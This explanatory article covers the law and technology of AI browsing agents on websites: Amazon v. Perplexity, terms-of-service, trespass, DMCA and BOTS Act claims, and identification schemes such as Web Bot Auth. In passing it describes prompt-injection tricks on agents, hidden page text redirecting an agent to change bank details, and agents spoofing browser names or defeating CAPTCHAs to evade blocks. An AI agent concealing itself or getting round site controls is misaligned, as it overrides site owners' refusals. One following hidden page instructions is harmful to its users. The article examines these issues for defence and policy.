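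When a shopping agent makes a mistake, Amazon may have to process a return, investigate a payment or restore an account, even if it never agreed to work with the agent. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for a company whose agent serves millions of customers, but an agent placing one customer's order is more like a friend who picks up the meal, which restaurants don't usually object to.

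Security is a better reason for Amazon's caution than the court's opinion might suggest. Tricks like those Guardio and Zenity used on Comet could cost an Amazon customer money and leave Amazon to resolve the dispute. Amazon still had to prove its case on the evidence before the court, but a site with thousands of such agents in its accounts would have good reason to want to identify them.

Amazon's strongest argument is that agents should identify themselves, since an agent can serve its user without passing as a human shopper. But a site could use that information to block every competitor's agent, so Perplexity had a real reason to refuse. Disclosure would be easier to accept if sites had to give a good reason for blocking an agent, but the Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't require this.

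### Other ways a site can sue

Other laws don't depend on what "access" means in the CFAA:

| Legal route | What it covers | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Breaking terms that someone has accepted | The user |
| Trespass to chattels | Harmful interference with property, such as a server | A developer or browser host with heavy traffic |
| Copyright law | Getting around access controls on copyrighted works | A developer or browser host that does this, or supplies tools for it |
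| BOTS Act | Getting around a ticket seller's limits or queue | The buyer, and anyone who operates the software |

#### Contract

Amazon is already using its terms against other agents. On September 20, 2026, it began to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers had accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon also said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords and that the company keeps what users share in secure storage. This only partly addresses Amazon's complaint, because a company can store a password without showing it to the model.

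A site can win a claim for breach of its terms of service even if its CFAA claim fails. The company hiQ Labs collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

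The user of an ordinary agent faces the most risk under a site's terms of service, because the user has usually accepted them. If an electricity supplier's terms forbid agents, a customer who uses one to fetch their own bill breaks the contract. The supplier would probably block the agent or suspend the account before suing, since one download causes little loss.

A developer that never accepted the terms is harder to sue for breaking them. The site might instead claim tortious interference, which means deliberately causing someone else to break a contract. A warning letter would help the site's case, because the developer could no longer say it didn't know about the terms.

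An agent that clicks "I agree" may also bind its user to terms the user hasn't seen. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for someone even if no person reviewed what it did. This is a good reason to leave the click to the user.

#### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interference with movable property, and US website owners have used it to protect their servers. In California, the owner has to show some damage to the computer system or its operation. The state's Supreme Court set this requirement in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about unwanted emails to Intel's employees.

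An agent that downloads one bill will not noticeably slow down the supplier's servers, so its user faces little risk. A developer or browser host whose agents send thousands of requests a minute faces more risk, especially if it ignores rate limits.

Goldman sees a difficult choice in such cases. If courts enforce every site's restrictions, people might have to check whether they are allowed to visit a site before opening it. But Amazon had clearly refused access, and sites need some legal protection against hostile traffic. Courts could limit the claim by requiring proof of harm, but that would not help a site that objects to an agent for other reasons.

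#### Copyright law and anti-bot systems

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it restricts the supply of tools made mainly for that purpose. An anti-bot system might count as such a measure, but it has to operate with the copyright owner's authority, and these systems often protect pages full of content that the site's operator doesn't own.

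Google sued SerpApi, a company that collects and sells Google's search results, alleging that it had evaded SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping scrapers out. In July 2026 a California judge dismissed the complaint because Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose content appeared in the results, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. The judge allowed Google to try again, as Masnick (2026) notes in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*.

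A similar case in New York has gone better for the website. Reddit sued SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity over Reddit posts taken from Google's search results. Reddit claims that the scrapers bypassed SearchGuard and that Perplexity used their services. On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition but let the core of the case continue.

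According to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*, the two results differed because Google had referred only in general terms to its licences for copyrighted content, while Reddit pointed to a licence agreement with Google that expressly prohibits certain uses of its data.

SerpApi (2026) argues that Reddit should not be able to sue, because users own their posts and Reddit doesn't control SearchGuard. This is a serious objection, since the DMCA protects copyright owners, not websites as such. But the defendants have had little success in ending the case early. In December the court also largely refused to dismiss the claims against Oxylabs, one of the scraping companies (Koenig, 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*). Oxylabs's services have legitimate uses and the company is based in Lithuania, but neither fact was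 enough to get it out of the suit.

Courts have neither treated every anti-bot system as an access control under copyright law nor excluded such systems. Their rulings decide only which allegations can proceed. A supplier would probably struggle to use the DMCA against an agent that passed a CAPTCHA to fetch a bill, since the CAPTCHA mainly protects accounts. A newspaper would have a better claim against an agent that got around its paywall, because it usually owns its articles and uses the paywall to control who reads them. Developers and browser hosts face an additional risk if they supply a tool made mainly to defeat such controls.

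#### Ticket buying

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids bypassing a security measure or access control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or keep its queue in order. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part in the bypassing, or knew or should have known how the tickets were obtained. The Federal Trade Commission and state authorities enforce the law.

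The ban on getting around these controls applies even if the buyer doesn't resell the tickets, so a fan who tells an agent to buy two seats could be at risk if the agent defeats the CAPTCHA or skips the queue. Authorities are more likely to pursue large resellers, though.

In 2007, Ticketmaster sued RMG, the developer of software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets, and won on several legal grounds. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software themselves, but RMG helped relay their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Goldman asks whether only the brokers would be responsible under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

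The Ninth Circuit didn't answer that, but RMG went further than supplying a tool. A browser host that changes its agents' network addresses to avoid blocks, or solves CAPTCHAs for them, also takes an active part in getting past the barrier. That would make it harder for the host to blame the user, who may not know this is happening.

### Outside the United States

The Ninth Circuit's decision does not bind courts in the UK or the EU. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who causes a computer to perform a function to gain access they know is unauthorised. This wording might cover a developer whose servers direct the user's browser, even if those servers never contact the website.

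A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentionally accessing an information system without permission by breaching a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. A court would have to decide whether a CAPTCHA is such a measure, and whether access to one customer's bill is a minor case.

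## Letting agents identify themselves to websites

An electricity supplier may be willing to admit its customers' agents but not programs that guess passwords. An anti-bot score only estimates whether a visitor is software, not whose software it is. An agent could give its name, but the site would need a way to check it. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, provides one by having the agent sign its requests.

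### Why names and network addresses are weak proof

The user-agent string is text that the visitor's own software writes. Any scraper can call itself Chrome or Googlebot, as Srinivasan points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (2026). Honest agents also have a reason to use a browser's name. Many run on Chromium, the open-source software that Chrome is built on, and some pages may not display properly for a browser they don't recognise.

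Many agents don't give websites a distinctive name. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found six that used user-agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses. For 21 of the 30, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced which visitors supplied AI chatbots with text from the researchers' own websites. Some visitors used their declared names and others used generic ones. Claude's text came through a third-party search crawler called Bravebot, so blocking only Anthropic's crawlers would not have stopped it.

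Lists of network addresses have different problems, which Meunier and Major describe in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the current draft of the standard. An agent on a rented server uses addresses that belong to the cloud company, so a website may not be able to tell which customer is using them. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. An agent on the user's laptop uses the user's home network address, which doesn't distinguish it from the user.

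### How Web Bot Auth works

A digital signature relies on a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message, but nobody can use it to make a new signature. If someone changes one character of the message, the check fails. Web Bot Auth uses these signatures to identify an agent to any site, and passkeys use the same principle to identify a user to one site.

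The process has four steps:

1. **Publish.** The operator puts its public key in a directory at a fixed place on its own domain.
2. **Sign.** The agent's software signs selected parts of each request, together with the times at which the signature starts and expires.
3. **Check.** The site, or a security company in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature and the times. It can store the key for later requests.
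4. **Decide.** The site applies its own rules to the visitor it has identified.

A request for the electricity bill might look like this, in simplified form:

```
GET /bills/november
Host: supplier.example
Signature-Agent: assistant.example
Signature-Input: covers = method, host, path, signature-agent
                 created = 10:00:00, expires = 10:01:00
                 key = ba3e64, tag = web-bot-auth
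Signature: k7Qz93...
```

The first two lines are the request to the supplier for the bill. "Signature-Agent" names the domain that publishes the key. "Signature-Input" lists what the signature covers, how long it is valid and which key to use. The last line is the signature.

If someone copied this request and changed the path to the page for bank details, the check would fail because the signature covers the path. But the draft also allows a signature that covers only the site's domain and the agent's, which would work for any page on the site until it expired. Encryption normally hides requests from outsiders, but intermediaries that handle the traffic may see them. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026).

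The signature also doesn't cover text the agent enters in a form, unless the agent adds a digest of that text to the signed parts. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. Adding the digest would be worth the extra work for an agent that changes a tariff or places an order.

If a thief gets the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its directory. The operator cannot notify sites that have already stored the public key, so they may accept the thief's signatures until their copies expire. In the draft's sample directory, that takes up to a day.

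A check can also be inconclusive, for example when the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified, neither a pass nor a failure, and to fall back on their other checks.

### Amazon's AgentCore Browser

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser, which AWS hosts for developers' agents, supports Web Bot Auth as a preview feature that is off by default. Once a developer turns it on, the browser signs every request. According to AWS, security systems from Cloudflare, HUMAN Security, Akamai and DataDome can check the signatures.

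A site that uses one of these companies can block all bots, admit any verified bot, or admit particular bots for particular purposes. AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* illustrates the third option with a financial company, FinCo, whose agents visit its vendors' websites. A vendor could identify FinCo's agents by their signature, allow them 100 requests a minute, forbid them to create accounts, and block all other signed agents. An electricity supplier could similarly let an agent download bills but block it from the page for bank details.

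The FinCo rule is a hypothetical example. It requires each customer to have its own key, and AWS plans to introduce customer-specific keys once the protocol is final. For now, AWS signs with one key for the whole service, so a supplier can recognise AgentCore but not the customer behind the agent. If one customer's agent causes trouble, the supplier may have to slow down or block every customer's agents. Meunier and Major advise against sharing a key between unrelated agents. Their draft also allows an agent and its hosted browser to sign the same request separately, so the site could tell them apart.

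AWS says that signing reduces CAPTCHAs, but gives no figure. The effect must vary by site, because signing only helps on sites that use a supported security company and whose owners admit verified bots. A developer can measure it by running the same tasks on the same sites with signing on and off, in random order, and counting both CAPTCHAs and completed tasks. Completed tasks matter because a site may refuse the agent without showing a CAPTCHA.

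A site choosing to waive a CAPTCHA for a signed agent is very different from a browser host offering an automatic solver, which AWS describes as bypassing controls that site owners intended.

### Progress and support

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and the draft's two authors work for Cloudflare and Google. The charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth* set April 2026 as the date for submitting the main specifications for approval. The working group missed that date and did not adopt the protocol as its own draft until September 1, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The protocol's details may still change.

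Companies have started signing requests before the final version is out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that, of the 30 agents it covered, only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Google has since started to sign some requests from Google-Agent, which visits pages when a user asks it to, according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google recommends sites continue to rely mainly on IP addresses and user-agent strings.

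Meta seems to have followed in October. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, noticed that Meta had been signing some requests from its assistant Muse since about October 12. Meta had not announced this, and the number of signed requests was still small. Amazon had begun to block Muse three weeks earlier, complaining in part that it did not identify itself, but the timing alone doesn't show that the block led Meta to sign requests.

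Payment companies are interested as well. Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare on payment schemes for agents that use the same kind of signature.

### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a certain address signed certain parts of a request, but not that the signer is honest. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, then move to a new domain when sites block the first. The signature mainly helps a site recognise a visitor it has dealt with before, so the site still has to learn which visitors to trust.

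It also does not show that a user authorised the task. The IETF group's charter excludes authenticating the user. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, treats who sent the agent and what that person allowed as separate checks. An electricity supplier needs to make both checks before it lets an agent change a tariff. Tokens that carry a user's permission can show what the person allowed.

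A signed agent can also misbehave. If hidden text on a page tricks it into changing the customer's bank details, its software will sign that request like any other. Loosemore recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the change. These work even when an agent uses the customer's own browser and the site can't tell that software is clicking.

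An authenticated agent identity doesn't prove to a site that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use one too.

A site doesn't have to admit an agent that signs its requests. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* explains that the company's customers can allow, challenge, delay or block verified bots. A site also can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a bot, because people's browsers don't normally sign requests either.

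### Who gains and who loses

Cloudflare has a lot of influence over this system. It proposed the protocol, checks signatures for the sites on its network, and requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified. Galilee, Papper and Galloni reply for the company in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that anyone can implement the standards and that site owners choose their own identity providers.

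Most sites that use Web Bot Auth leave the signature check to a company that screens their traffic, although a supplier could check signatures itself without Cloudflare. A few companies may therefore decide, through their registers and default settings, which agents get in. Open standards make it easier for a site to change provider, but many sites will probably keep the defaults. The IETF group has promised to address the effects on the openness of the web and to avoid bottlenecks.

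Signing is cheap for small developers because it takes only a domain, a key and some code, which cost much less than a block of network addresses. Getting sites to recognise the agent is harder. A student's agent may sign every request correctly and still be unknown to every site, while AWS registers AgentCore's keys with the security companies automatically. Small developers may therefore end up renting a large company's browser for its reputation. Sites could reduce this problem by allowing unknown signed agents a low rate of requests and raising the limit for those that behave well.

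Signing also removes an agent's anonymity. Meunier and Major accept this and write that the protocol is the wrong choice for an agent meant to stay anonymous. They advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, not a person. The signature then identifies the company whose assistant is visiting, but not the customer who sent it. This does little to protect the privacy of someone who runs their own agent from their own domain, because every site the agent visits can record the same name.

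### The incentive to conceal

Honest agents may gain nothing by identifying themselves. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, which Schneier published in September 2026, includes an email signed by an AI agent called Tenner. Tenner had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and was not allowed to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The email says that in 20 hours, CAPTCHAs and checks on the agent's network address stopped it, but no identity check did. It also says that sites refused the agent in the same way whether or not it declared itself.

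Schneier accepts that a person may have written the email, and one visitor's account is weak evidence either way. But the argument doesn't depend on who made it. If sites detect 70% of the agents that hide, an agent that hides gets in 30% of the time. It is then better off declaring itself only if sites admit more than 30% of declared agents, or if getting caught brings a penalty. Perplexity declined to identify its shopping agent for much the same reason.

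*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) argues that many agents would follow sites' rules if they could. Sites could then welcome those agents and concentrate on detecting the rest. Web Bot Auth supports this by letting a site respond to an unsigned request by asking for a signature, so a cooperative agent learns that identifying itself may help. But the paper concedes that not every site will want to welcome agents, even those that follow its rules. A site funded by advertising, for example, gains little from visitors who don't look at ads.

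Sites can't rely on signatures alone. Many agents never identify themselves, and *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that voluntary schemes are ineffective against them. So a site that wants agents to identify themselves needs both good detection and some benefit for those that sign.

The incentive explains why agents hide their identity, but it doesn't justify doing so. If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself, it has refused access, and an agent that hides its identity to get in exceeds its authority.

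### Other routes for agents

Some sites offer an official programming interface that lets software request data directly instead of clicking through pages. If the electricity supplier had one, an assistant could use it with an OAuth token limited to reading bills.

WebMCP is a newer option that works inside an ordinary webpage. The site describes its functions to the agent, such as "download bill" with a field for the month, and the agent calls the function instead of looking for the right button. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* recommends adding such functions. But they run in the user's existing session, so by themselves they don't identify the agent or keep it out of the rest of the account.

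Sites could also publish rules for agents in a standard file. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes one called agents.txt, with separate rules for each type of visitor. In its example, a personal assistant may read up to 100,000 tokens (small units of text) a day without logging in, while a crawler that collects training data needs a licence. The server would apply the rule for the agent's declared purpose. However, an agent can declare a false purpose, and a signature would show who made the declaration but not whether it was true.

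Ways for agents to open their own accounts are less developed. Tenner's email describes a marketplace for AI agents that accepted a newly generated key with no identity check. But the only task that would have paid out in time required $13.27 in advance, more than the agent had. A deposit discourages bulk abuse, as CAPTCHAs were meant to, but doesn't require the visitor to be human. Other sites may try to keep agents out. A second email to Schneier, also signed by an agent, reports that 8 of 257 application forms on the social network Lemmy contained instructions meant to expose language models. An agent that notices such an instruction should treat it as a refusal.

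#### Anonymous tokens

An anonymous token shows a site that a visitor is within a limit without showing who they are. Apple introduced a version in 2022, but it works only on devices whose software the manufacturer controls. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes a design called PACT, which doesn't depend on approved hardware:

1. A site that already knows the user, for example because they pay for a subscription, gives their browser an endorsement.
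2. When the user visits another site, the browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential with an allowance attached.
3. The browser shows this credential on later visits. The site learns only whether the visitor is within its limit.
4. The site raises or lowers the allowance according to the visitor's behaviour, without seeing the balance.

An agent could carry its user's credential, and its bad behaviour would then reduce the user's allowance. Alternatively, the operator could issue endorsements for its agents.

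Because this privacy prevents a site from seeing who issued an endorsement, the site has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, set for the least reliable issuer it accepts. Mozilla also acknowledges a risk of centralisation if one service manages the limits for many sites. PACT is still a design, and its privacy and security need a full analysis. Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* that Cloudflare and Google are exploring related tokens to limit how often AI agents can make requests.

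These routes suit different tasks:

| Route | What the site learns | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which published key signed the request | Agents that visit many sites | It does not show what the user allowed |
| Programming interface with a limited token | Which application is asking, and what it may do | Regular access to one account | The site has to build it |
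| WebMCP | Which function the agent calls | Reliable actions on a page | The agent still has the user's whole session |
| Anonymous token | Whether the visitor is within a limit | Public pages | The site cannot tell whose agent caused a problem |

Anonymity adds little for the electricity bill because the customer has to log in anyway. A token that can only read bills is the best choice if the supplier offers one, and a signed browser is the next best. An anonymous token would be more useful earlier, when the customer's agent compares the public tariffs of ten suppliers and none of them needs to know who is asking.
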